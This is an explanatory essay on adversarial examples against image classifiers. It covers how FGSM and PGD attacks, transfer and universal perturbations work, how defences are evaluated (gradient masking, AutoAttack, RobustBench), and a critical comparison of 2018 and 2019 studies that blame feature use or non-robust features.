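# Can neural networks be made robust to adversarial attack by using features more insightfully?

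## Adversarial examples, features and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still give it the original label. The classic case is a photograph of a dog that looks unchanged but that the model now labels "ostrich". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described the effect in deep networks, and it turned out to be general. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, list attacks on systems that detect objects, trace their outlines and track them through video. They also count more than 3,000 papers on attacks and defences since the start of 2018, when their previous survey ended.

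Despite all that work, no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them. Whether such a defence is possible depends a good deal on why the networks fail.

### What an image classifier computes

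A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and airplanes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. That makes 3,072 numbers per image, each between 0 and 1. A classifier turns these numbers into ten class scores, called logits, and its predicted label is the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

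A small increase in one of the 3,072 input values raises some class scores and lowers others, by amounts that anyone with access to the network can calculate. The gradient is the list of these sensitivities, one per input value. Training uses the same calculation, but keeps the image fixed and adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network did on the correct label. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

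We can also picture each image as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points where those classes tie for the highest score. An adversarial perturbation moves an image a short distance across such a boundary, even though a person would still put the image in the same class.

Szegedy and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel value within the valid range. They found such a change for every image they tried, in every network they studied. On AlexNet, then a leading network for photographs, the average change was about 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two of the 255 steps between the lowest and highest values in an ordinary image file.

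Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes, because the direction of a change matters much more than its size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the same researchers added noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, and the network still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes roughly sixteen times smaller brought accuracy to 0%.

### Perturbation budgets

The change to an image needs a numerical limit, because otherwise an attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. Researchers call this limit the perturbation budget and usually state it in one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255, the common choice for CIFAR-10, lets the attacker alter all 3,072 values, each by at most about 0.031. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, calculated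 as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The two norms can rank the same changes differently. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74. Switching a single value from 0 to 1 gives an L2 length of only 1, but it changes that value by about 32 times the L-infinity budget. Neither norm measures how different two images look to people. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used L-infinity but called for better notions of perceptual similarity. A visible sticker on a road sign falls outside both budgets. Researchers use the norms because they are precise, and a robustness claim means nothing unless it specifies one.

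Once the budget is fixed, two figures describe a classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the budget, so a better attack found later can only lower this figure.

### Many tiny changes add up

Why should a change of 0.031 per value do anything? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that needs only arithmetic. Take the simplest possible class score, a linear one: multiply each of the 3,072 values by a weight and add up the results. The attacker raises every value whose weight is positive by ε and lowers every value whose weight is negative by ε. Each of these changes pushes the score the same way, so the total shift is

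ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₃₀₇₂|).

If the 3,072 weights have an average magnitude of 0.01, their magnitudes sum to 30.72, and an aligned change of ε = 8/255 to every value moves the score by 0.96. Changing one value alone would move it by about 0.0003. If the direction of each change is random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift is then 0.017 if the weights are all about equal in magnitude, some 55 times smaller than the aligned shift. This ratio is roughly the square root of 3,072, so it grows with the size of the image. Heavy noise can therefore leave a network's prediction unchanged while a faint, aligned pattern changes it. Whether a shift of 0.96 changes the label depends on how far ahead the winning class was.

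Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because such parts are easy to train. If so, an attacker can treat a network as approximately linear around a given image and alter the image in a single step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, then moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. They named this the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST, with a large ε of 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

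The method's success is decent evidence for the linear explanation, but not proof. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test. If the explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same linear piece of the network's function. They lay in different pieces, and the function bent more along the attack direction than along random ones, so the explanation is not literally true. The arithmetic about aligned changes still holds, and Mądry and colleagues found that for small perturbation budgets the loss is often linear enough for the one-step attack to end up close to where stronger attacks do.

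### Stronger attacks, and attacks that travel

For larger budgets one step is too crude, and the usual tool is projected gradient descent. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient of the loss, moves every value a small distance α in the direction of its sign, and pulls back any value that has strayed outside the budget. Then the attacker does it again, typically for tens of steps:

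new x = project( x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x) ).

Mądry and colleagues ran this procedure from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at different perturbations but with very similar losses, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. Using more steps and starting points still made the attack stronger. One of their MNIST networks kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from a single start, but 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starts.

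They used the same attack to build a defence called adversarial training. Throughout training, this method generates new attacked versions of the training images and fits the network to label them correctly. Formally, it seeks the weights that minimise the loss when an attacker chooses, for each image, the perturbation within the budget that maximises the loss.

So far the attacker has known everything about the network, which is the white-box setting. In the black-box setting the attacker cannot see inside the network, but attacks can still succeed because adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. This is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They took perturbations made for one network and scaled them up to an average of 0.1 per value. A network of a different size trained on the same half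 then erred on 98% of the images, and a network trained on the other half erred on 43%. Random noise of that size caused under 3% errors. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained for the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier. To check this, they fed examples made for a deep network to a simple linear-type model. When both erred, the two models chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

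A single pattern can even change a network's label for most images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built such patterns by going through 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Whenever the current pattern failed on a photograph, they added the smallest change that would alter its label, then shrank the pattern back to the limit of 10 steps out of 255. The finished patterns changed the predicted label for between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on which of six networks they attacked. The pattern computed for one network, VGG-19, also changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five. Retraining a network on such patterns helped only a little, as a new pattern still changed 76.2% of its labels, down from 93.7%.

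Overfitting, in the sense of quirks that one network learned from one training set, cannot easily explain this. Universal perturbations suggest that many networks respond to the same directions in image space, whatever the photograph.

### How defences come to look better than they are

One successful attack is enough to break a defense, so a defender has to show that none exists. Defenders who test only against standard attacks tend to overestimate robustness. The usual reason is gradient masking, where a defense makes a model appear robust by hiding useful gradients from the attack, without improving the model's decisions.

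A defence might round every colour value to a coarse grid before classifying. A tiny change to the input then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and projected gradient descent cannot make progress, even though the decision boundary is about as close as it was. An attacker who knows about the rounding can get past it by running the image through the real defence and then computing the gradient as if the rounding step were not there. This is an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence.

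*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) systematically examined nine defences from a single leading conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Some used operations without a usable gradient, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations together that the gradient exploded or vanished. The attackers overcame the randomness by averaging gradients over many random draws. Their new attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The two defences that didn't mask gradients both used adversarial training, and the one by Mądry and colleagues still had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

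Five signs suggest gradient masking: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, an unlimited budget fails to bring accuracy to zero, random search succeeds where gradients fail, or a larger budget does not help the attacker. Researchers can also plot the loss around an image. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) shows a loss surface so spiky that plain gradient descent was unlikely to succeed on it. The absence of all five signs is weaker evidence against masking than people came to assume. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) constructed a counterexample that passes the checklist even though masking accounts for its robustness.

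A defender's report of having run an adaptive attack is not enough to show that a defence is robust. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen published defences that the defenders had tried to evaluate with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the attackers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

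### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein automated much of the work of testing defenses with AutoAttack, presented in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance, so defenders cannot weaken the test by tuning it badly. Two are versions of projected gradient descent with different loss functions. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients, which makes it useful against gradient masking. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

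In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a public leaderboard on top of this, with separate rankings for L-infinity and L2 budgets. By 2022 it covered more than 120 models and listed both the AutoAttack accuracy and the best known accuracy for each (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls it the most widely used benchmark of its kind.

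This is in tension with what Tramèr and colleagues concluded, but the two can be reconciled by giving low and high AutoAttack scores different weight. A low score is conclusive evidence that a network is not robust, since anyone can check the adversarial examples. A high score is fairly good evidence of robustness for a conventional network with usable gradients. For a defence with randomness or unusual processing steps, a high score mostly means that someone should now write an attack specifically for it.

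### What "feature" means

Much of the argument about why networks fail is an argument about features, and researchers use the word for at least three different things.

In the broadest sense, a feature is any function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a number. The number might measure how green the image is or how strongly one unit inside the network responds to it.

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) use "feature" to mean a direction in image space. Each direction is a pattern of pixel values, 3,072 of them for CIFAR-10, and the feature's strength is how much of that pattern a photograph contains. Anyone can add the pattern to a photograph or subtract it. A universal perturbation is a pattern of this kind.

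Researchers who study the inside of networks usually use "feature" to mean a direction in activation space, where the coordinates are the responses of the units in one layer. Szegedy and colleagues gave an early reason to study directions instead of single units. They collected the images that most excited a given unit, did the same for random combinations of units, and found that both sets looked equally meaningful. A direction in activation space doesn't correspond to one fixed image pattern, because how far a pattern moves the layer's activations along that direction depends on the rest of the image. Directions can overlap, which lets a layer represent more features than it has dimensions (superposition).

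Directions of either kind also define functions of the input, so the meanings are easy to confuse, but a result about one need not hold for the others. Feature use, by contrast, is how the network combines its responses to features, whatever those features are, into a decision.

Jetley and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to the way networks use features. An effective defence, they wrote, must lead to "a fundamentally more insightful (and likely complicated) use of features". The main rival view attributes the vulnerability to the features themselves. On that view, natural images contain non-robust features, which predict the label on ordinary data but which an attacker can reverse with a perturbation of the allowed size. A network trained only for accuracy will learn these features because they improve its accuracy. A third possibility is that no classifier can be both accurate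 and robust. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a large enough deep network can at least represent a function that resists small perturbations, but that does not show that any training method can find one from a realistic amount of data, or that it would be as accurate as an ordinary network.

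## The 2018 experiments that blamed the use of features

In 2018, Jetley and colleagues argued that neural networks are easy to fool for the same reason that they label new photographs well. The common view at the time was that this vulnerability was a separate defect that needed repair. On their account, an attacker adds to an image the same patterns that the network uses to classify ordinary images, so nobody can remove the weakness and keep the accuracy. They call these patterns features, by which they mean directions in image space.

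### How to find the directions a network responds to

A CIFAR-10 image can vary in 3,072 independent directions, most of which make almost no difference to the label. To find the directions that matter, Jetley and colleagues adapted a method from research on universal perturbations. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) had studied what shape a decision boundary must have for one pattern to change the label of most images.

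If the boundary near each image is flat, the shortest route across it is the perpendicular. Take the distance from an image to its boundary as 1. If the perpendiculars for different images all lie within a space of m dimensions, a step in a single direction can cross most of the boundaries with a length on the order of √m. Random noise in all 3,072 dimensions needs a length on the order of √3,072, or about 55. This bound works well for linear classifiers, where m is one less than the number of classes. In deep networks the perpendiculars spread over more dimensions, and the bound becomes too loose to explain why such small patterns succeed.

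If the boundary curves toward an image, an attacker can cross it by moving the image sideways. Suppose an image is 1 unit from the boundary and, in a flat slice through image space, the region where the image keeps its label fits inside a circle of radius 5 that touches the boundary at its nearest point. Moving parallel to the boundary at that point would never cross it if it were flat. Here the attacker crosses after at most 3 units, because half the chord of the circle is √(5² − 4²) = 3. A tighter circle makes this distance shorter. If the boundary bends this way along the same directions for most images, one pattern can change most labels. The proof also gives a way to construct universal perturbations, since random vectors from the space of shared curved directions should work.

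Adversarial perturbations do lie more along such directions than random noise does. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports how much of a perturbation's length lay in the 200 most curved shared directions of two small networks. For random noise the fraction was 0.25, as chance predicts for 200 directions out of 3,072. For adversarial perturbations it was 0.64 in one network and 0.60 in the other. In the peer-reviewed version, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) describe the boundary near ordinary images as flat along most directions.

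Jetley and colleagues turned this into a search for the directions that belong to a particular class. For the class "frog" it runs like this:

1. Take the images that the network does not label "frog".
2. Push each one to the nearest point where "frog" ties with its current label. The tool for this is DeepFool, an attack that treats the boundary as flat, steps to where it should be, and repeats from there.
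3. At that point, compute the Hessian of the difference between the two class scores. This is a table of second derivatives, 3,072 × 3,072, which records how the gradient changes after a small step in any direction.
4. Average these tables over all the images and compute the eigenvectors of the average.

Each eigenvector is a direction in image space, so it can be displayed as a picture. Its eigenvalue measures how sharply the boundary curves along that direction, averaged over the images. Steps along a direction with a large positive eigenvalue should move images into the "frog" class, and steps along one with a large negative eigenvalue should move them out of it. Steps along a direction with an eigenvalue near zero should have no effect.

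These networks are piecewise linear, so the second derivative, which would measure curvature, is zero wherever it exists. The researchers instead estimated curvature from differences between gradients at nearby points, which amounts to smoothing the boundary first.

### A deer with stripes

After finding the directions, they added s times a pattern to an image and plotted the class score against s. One of the "frog" patterns in Network-in-Network, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, looks like faint diamond-shaped stripes. Adding a small amount of it to a photograph of a deer makes the network classify the photograph as a frog, and it has much the same effect on photographs of other things. A second pattern makes the network classify frogs as something else.

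In these curves, the "frog" score is lowest near some point and climbs steadily on either side, so subtracting the stripes works about as well as adding them. Jetley and colleagues suggest that this symmetry comes from ordinary photographs, where contrast often flips without changing the label. For example, a black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds. Networks trained on MNIST may not show the symmetry, since its digits always have the same contrast.

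The curves for different photographs also look alike. The rest of the photograph moves the whole curve up or down but hardly changes its shape. The score is therefore close to a sum:

F(image) ≈ G(amount of the pattern) + H(everything else in the image).

This is additive separability, meaning that the stripes add about the same amount to the "frog" score whether they lie over a pond, a deer or an airplane. It also explains why universal perturbations tend to push images of every kind into the same few classes.

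The effect held across whole datasets. Jetley and colleagues checked one randomly chosen class in each of four pairings: LeNet on MNIST, Network-in-Network and AlexNet on CIFAR-10, and VGG on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. As they added more of a positive pattern to the images, the median score of its class overtook the highest rival score. Negative patterns had the reverse effect, and flat directions left the scores unchanged over a wide range of amounts.

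Some of this tidiness comes from the method. Averaging over many images keeps a direction that affects all of them in the same way, but cancels out one that pushes some images towards "frog" and others away. Jetley and colleagues acknowledged that their search succeeds because the responses are so separable. It would miss any context-dependent features the network also has. The more of the network's accuracy comes from the shared directions, the less this matters.

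### Accuracy and attacks in the same place

To find out, they kept only the part of each image that lies along a chosen set of directions and gave the result to the unmodified network. If the chosen directions are the perpendicular unit columns of a matrix Q, this replaces the image x with QQᵀx. In many cases, a relatively small number of the most curved directions was enough to determine the network's decisions, and it hardly mattered whether the curvature was positive or negative. Keeping the same number of flat directions preserved much less accuracy.

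Accuracy on training images and on new images was almost identical along the most curved directions and diverged only along the less important ones. The network's vulnerable directions therefore reflect something that also holds for new images, which is further evidence against overfitting as the explanation.

The researchers then projected perturbations from DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method onto the same sets of directions. The sets that were most useful for classification also contained the largest share of the perturbations' length.

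This suggested a shortcut that doesn't require Hessians. They stacked the DeepFool perturbations for many images into a matrix and computed its singular value decomposition, which lists perpendicular directions in order of how much of the collection they account for. These directions reproduced the earlier accuracy trends. The shortcut also made it feasible to analyse AlexNet on ImageNet, although they had to shrink the perturbations to 100 × 100 or 120 × 120 pixels to fit them into memory.

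In the most interesting experiment, Jetley and colleagues restricted the attack, DeepFool, to a given set of directions and had it find the smallest perturbation that succeeded. A small perturbation was enough when the part of the photograph in that set was still recognisable to a person, but a large one was needed when that part looked like nothing in particular. They concluded that "the issue is in the net's response to the features", not in the feature space.

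The experiment supports only part of that. It counts against the idea that networks are vulnerable because they rely on unusual directions in image space where people see nothing. But if a feature can be any function of the image, hundreds of directions allow for many different features. A person who recognises a deer in those directions responds to particular combinations of them, such as outlines and proportions, and the network may respond to quite different combinations. The diamond stripes, which have no obvious connection with frogs, fit the rival view fairly well, because a non-robust feature that happens to predict "frog" (the kind that experiments in 2019 looked for) could look like those stripes.

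### What removing the directions costs

If a few features make a network vulnerable, an obvious defence is to make the network ignore them. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2017) tried this in *DeepCloak*, treating the response of each unit just before the final classification layer as a feature. They ran clean and attacked versions of the same images through a network and added up how much each unit's response changed. Then, without retraining the network, they set the units that had changed most to zero.

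On a 164-layer network for CIFAR-10, masking 1% of the 256 units raised accuracy under attack from 29.61% to 39.23%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.30% to 93.72%. Masking 2% gave 42.34% under attack and 91.32% on clean images. Masking more units brought no further gain under attack, and clean accuracy fell to about 90%. On VGG, both effects were small. Masking 8% of the units raised accuracy under attack from 23.60% to 26.09% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.03 percentage points. Gao and colleagues attacked the networks only with the one-step fast gradient sign method, so none of these figures is a robust accuracy in the strict sense.

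Jetley and colleagues predicted that any such defence must lose accuracy and leave the network just as vulnerable along the directions it still uses. They tested this with image compression, another popular way of discarding directions. They shrank 2,000 ImageNet photographs from 227 pixels a side, enlarged them again and gave them to AlexNet. They generated the perturbations by running DeepFool on AlexNet without the resizing step, and also tested them at up to ten times their original length.

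| Side after shrinking | Clean accuracy | Labels changed, original perturbation | Doubled | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no change) | 57.75% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 120 | 51.75% | 36.15% | 49.80% | 82.95% | 92.90% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

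The first three columns don't show how poorly the defence works against larger perturbations. Shrinking to 100 pixels cuts the fooling rate from 100% to 41.65% and lowers accuracy by 9.65 points. (The fooling rate here is the share of images whose label changes, whereas Akhtar and colleagues define it as the share of adversarial images that the model gets wrong.) But the perturbations change 88.30% of the labels when scaled up tenfold. Even then their length is only about 1.5% of the image's. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255, as the reported image lengths suggest, that is a change of about one step per value.

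DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance can restore the original label. Shrinking images to 200 pixels lowers accuracy by less than two points and already restores two thirds of the labels, but doubling the perturbation brings the fooling rate back to 77.25%. Oddly, the unscaled perturbations appear to fool the network more often as compression gets heavier, probably because compression changes some labels by itself and the count includes them.

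Scaling up the perturbation also lets the attacker change the image more, so the table alone can't show that the defence achieved nothing. A fairer test is to attack AlexNet with the resizing step included. Jetley and colleagues approximated this attack by confining DeepFool to directions that survive shrinking the image to 100 or 120 pixels, and report that it was as effective as before. This is much better evidence than the scaled perturbations, although it comes from a single network.

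### From the measurements to "more insightful" use

The argument for a new kind of defence goes as follows:

1. A fairly small set of image-space directions decides most of the network's labels.
2. The cheapest attacks lie in the same directions.
3. A defence that makes the network ignore those directions therefore costs accuracy.
4. The network still has to classify by whatever directions remain. Its response to them is as simple as before, so attacks along them still work.
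5. A defence that keeps the accuracy must keep the directions and change the network's response to them.

The projections and the confined attacks are good evidence that, in the networks tested, the same directions account for both accuracy and vulnerability. The downsampling experiment illustrates how discarding some of those directions reduces accuracy. The call for a different response is a conjecture, which Jetley and colleagues introduced with "we believe". Their experiments don't show that a response can be both accurate and robust.

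Jetley and colleagues removed information from networks that had already learned to depend on it, so the loss of accuracy is not surprising. A network that never had those directions available during training, or that had some reason to avoid them, might learn to classify by something else. An adversarially trained network would have been the natural comparison, but they did not run their analysis on one. A reviewer of the version they submitted to the NeurIPS conference raised a related point, asking how the framework fits defences that claim more robustness with a negligible loss of accuracy.

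A later paper, *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, reports that networks built and trained to have low curvature were more robust than standard networks and no less accurate. If so, a network can be accurate without strong curvature. However, a network can be more robust than a standard one and still not be very robust, because strong attacks can bring a standard network's accuracy close to zero.

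Another reviewer remarked that the link between discriminative and adversarial directions is simply what happens in linear classifiers. This is a serious objection, because a linear score depends only on the direction its weights define, so its accuracy and its vulnerability must both lie along that direction. Any classifier must be sensitive to some changes. A few strokes of ink turn a 3 into an 8 for people too, and nobody calls that an adversarial example. The overlap between the two sets of directions doesn't explain why such a small change is enough to fool a network. The separable response curves come closer to explaining it, because they show that the network responds to the stripes in the same way whatever the rest of the picture contains.

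A third reviewer complained that the work left open why accuracy and robustness conflict, whether the problem is solvable, and how to build a better defence. The published version still doesn't define "more insightful" or include a test for it.

The same measurements could help test whether a network uses features more insightfully. In these networks, a pattern adds about the same amount to a class score whatever else is in the image. In a network that used features more insightfully, the stripes might raise the "frog" score only when the rest of the image also fits a frog. The response curves would then change shape from one photograph to the next, which the same plots would show. Passing this test would not show that a network is robust, because an attacker can also alter the rest of the image, and a network with wildly irregular curves would pass too. Researchers would still have to measure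 the network's accuracy under an adaptive attack.

### The judge's features

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, had already proved what looks like the opposite conclusion. They split a classifier f₁ into a feature extractor g₁, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a simple decision step c₁, which turns those numbers into a label. They split the human judge, whom they call the oracle, into g₂ and c₂ in the same way. Features here are functions of the input.

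Distances d₁ and d₂ measure how similar two inputs are in the features of the classifier and of the judge. A classifier is "strong-robust" if it almost always gives the same label to two inputs that the judge finds similar and labels alike:

P( f₁(x) = f₁(x′) | f₂(x) = f₂(x′) and d₂(g₂(x), g₂(x′)) < δ₂ ) > 1 − η,

where δ₂ and η are small positive numbers. Under a continuity assumption, Wang and colleagues proved that a classifier meets this condition exactly when inputs that are close for the judge are also close for the classifier.

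It follows that a classifier that uses exactly the judge's features is robust and can be accurate. One that lacks some of those features but adds none of its own is robust but inaccurate. The extreme case is a classifier that gives every image the same label. A single unnecessary feature destroys robustness, however accurate the classifier is, because an attacker can change that feature without the judge noticing. The decision step does not affect robustness.

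That last claim depends heavily on the continuity assumption, which in the proofs means that any two inputs within some distance δ₁ of each other in the classifier's feature space get the same label. The proofs therefore assume that the decision step has a safety margin, when the practical question is how wide that margin is.

The same problem affects their result that the choice of norm does not matter once the classifier and the judge share a feature space. Suppose both use raw pixel values as features, and the classifier is linear. The result counts this classifier as robust for a small enough δ₂. But changes of 8/255 to every pixel value, though tiny in the L-infinity norm, can add up to a large shift in a linear score. Sharing the judge's features therefore does not protect the classifier against attacks within an ordinary perturbation budget. Conversely, a fixed budget limits how far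 an attacker can move an unnecessary feature, so one with little weight need not do much damage.

Much of the disagreement between Wang and colleagues and Jetley and colleagues is about where feature extraction ends and the use of features begins. Wang and colleagues place the boundary just before the final decision, so they count almost every layer as feature extraction, while Jetley and colleagues place it at the pixels and count almost every layer as use. Jetley and colleagues would therefore call the curved response to diamond stripes bad use, and Wang and colleagues would call it a badly learned feature. Either way, the remedy involves changing what the layers between the pixels and the final decision compute.

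On the oracle account, a robust classifier has to stop responding to the stripes, because a person ignores them when recognising a frog. Jetley and colleagues, however, expect a network to become less accurate when it stops responding to directions like these. Both could be right if the network loses accuracy because it has not yet learned the features that a person would use instead.

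## The 2019 experiments that blamed the features

A year after Jetley and colleagues blamed adversarial vulnerability on the way networks respond to features, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues at MIT (2019) blamed it on non-robust features. Training a network for accuracy doesn't favor a dog's ears over an equally predictive speckle that means nothing to people, so an attacker can fool the network by changing only the speckle. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they supported this view with two experiments that changed the training images but not the training method.

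### Useful features and robust features

Features here are functions of the image, the broadest sense of the word. Ilyas and colleagues scale each feature f to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data, and write the label y as +1 or −1 for a choice between two classes. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

where E means the average over the data. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ that the budget allows for each image:

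E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an attacker can push its correlation with the label below zero.

Suppose each input consists of two numbers. The first is +1 or −1 depending on the class, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The second is +0.1 or −0.1 depending on the class, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. An attacker can shift each number by up to 0.2. A classifier that uses only the first number gets about 84% of clean inputs right, and 79% under attack. One that uses only the second is almost always right on clean inputs and almost always wrong under attack. Under the definitions, the attack reduces the first number's usefulness from 0.71 to 0.57 and the second's from 0.995 to −0.995. Training for accuracy alone will put nearly all the weight on the second number.

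Ilyas and colleagues analysed a general version of this case, with two classes whose points form bell-shaped clouds. The most accurate classifier measures distance relative to the spread of the data, so a tiny step counts as large in a direction where the data vary little. The attacker's changes, however, are limited by ordinary L2 distance. They proved that the vulnerability comes from the mismatch between the two measures, and that adversarial training blends them, which makes the classifier less sensitive along low-variance directions even where those are useful. Robustness reduces accuracy in this setting, but not necessarily in others. They also gave a two-dimensional example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists but ordinary training fails to find it.

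The definition covers more than they intended. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out the linear case, where a feature is a weighted sum of pixel values with weights a. Its usefulness under attack is

E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖* / ‖a‖_Σ.

Here ‖a‖* is how far an attacker with a budget of 1 can move the weighted sum, and ‖a‖_Σ is how much the sum varies over the data. Goh looked for useful, non-robust features among the main directions of variation in CIFAR-10's trucks and frogs and found none, so he constructed some. One way to do this is to add up many weak, fragile directions. Another is to mix a robust, useful direction with a fragile, useless one, although all the predictive power of that mixture comes from its robust part. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust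 counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. The definition alone therefore can't establish anything about photographs, so the evidence has to come from the experiments.

### A training set with the non-robust features filtered out

Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete the fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues instead used an adversarially trained network as a filter, treating the activations in its last layer before the class scores as its features. They rebuilt every CIFAR-10 training image in four steps:

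1. Run the image through the robust network and record those activations.
2. Pick another training image at random.
3. Adjust the pixels of this second image by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to bring its activations as close as possible to the recorded ones.
4. Give the result the label of the first image.

The second image is unrelated to the label, so anything the procedure leaves unchanged in it should not help predict the label, and only the robust network's features should still do so. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested it on real photographs. As a control, they repeated the whole process with an ordinary network as the filter.

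| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, L2 budget 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

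A network trained without any attacked images kept 48.20% accuracy at the smaller attack budget, compared with 4.49% after ordinary training on the original photographs. Running projected gradient descent for up to 2,500 steps did not lower its accuracy much further. This is good evidence that the training images affect robustness, because the architecture and training method were ordinary. It doesn't show that non-robust features are the only cause of vulnerability, since adversarial training did far better at both budgets.

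Later tests with a larger budget make the result look much weaker. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and attacked with the standard L-infinity budget of 8/255. The network trained on rebuilt images kept 2.0% accuracy, which is close to no robustness, against 61.6% for adversarial training. Comparing these results with the original figures is a little unfair, because this budget allows changes more than three times as long, in L2 terms, as the larger budget in the table. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, also found limited robustness when they ran AutoAttack on such a network, and they doubt that anyone has extracted truly robust features from real photographs.

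Crawford and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features. That would reconcile the gap with the theory, but it makes the experiment less informative, because if the filter left many of those features in, the result doesn't show how robust a network would be without them.

### Training images with the wrong labels

In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new label for each photograph in the training set, such as "frog" for a photograph of a dog. They used projected gradient descent to alter the photograph, within an L2 budget of 0.5, so that an ordinary network would classify it as a frog. To a person it still looked like a dog. They then trained a new network on the altered photographs with their new labels, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

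With random new labels, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. When every class instead took the label of the next class in the list, it reached 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. These are clean accuracies, and the paper doesn't report robust accuracy for these networks. If the theory is right, their robust accuracy should be very low, because the networks had only non-robust features to learn from.

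The fixed rule gives lower numbers but better evidence, because it labels every dog "frog", so a network that learned from what people can see would call real dogs frogs. The new network gave the correct label to 43.7% of the test photographs and the shifted label to 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues generated the perturbations with a robust network, a network trained on the resulting images gave the correct label to only 5.8% and the shifted label to 65.5%. Small perturbations made against a robust network evidently carried too little information to outweigh the visible content of the images.

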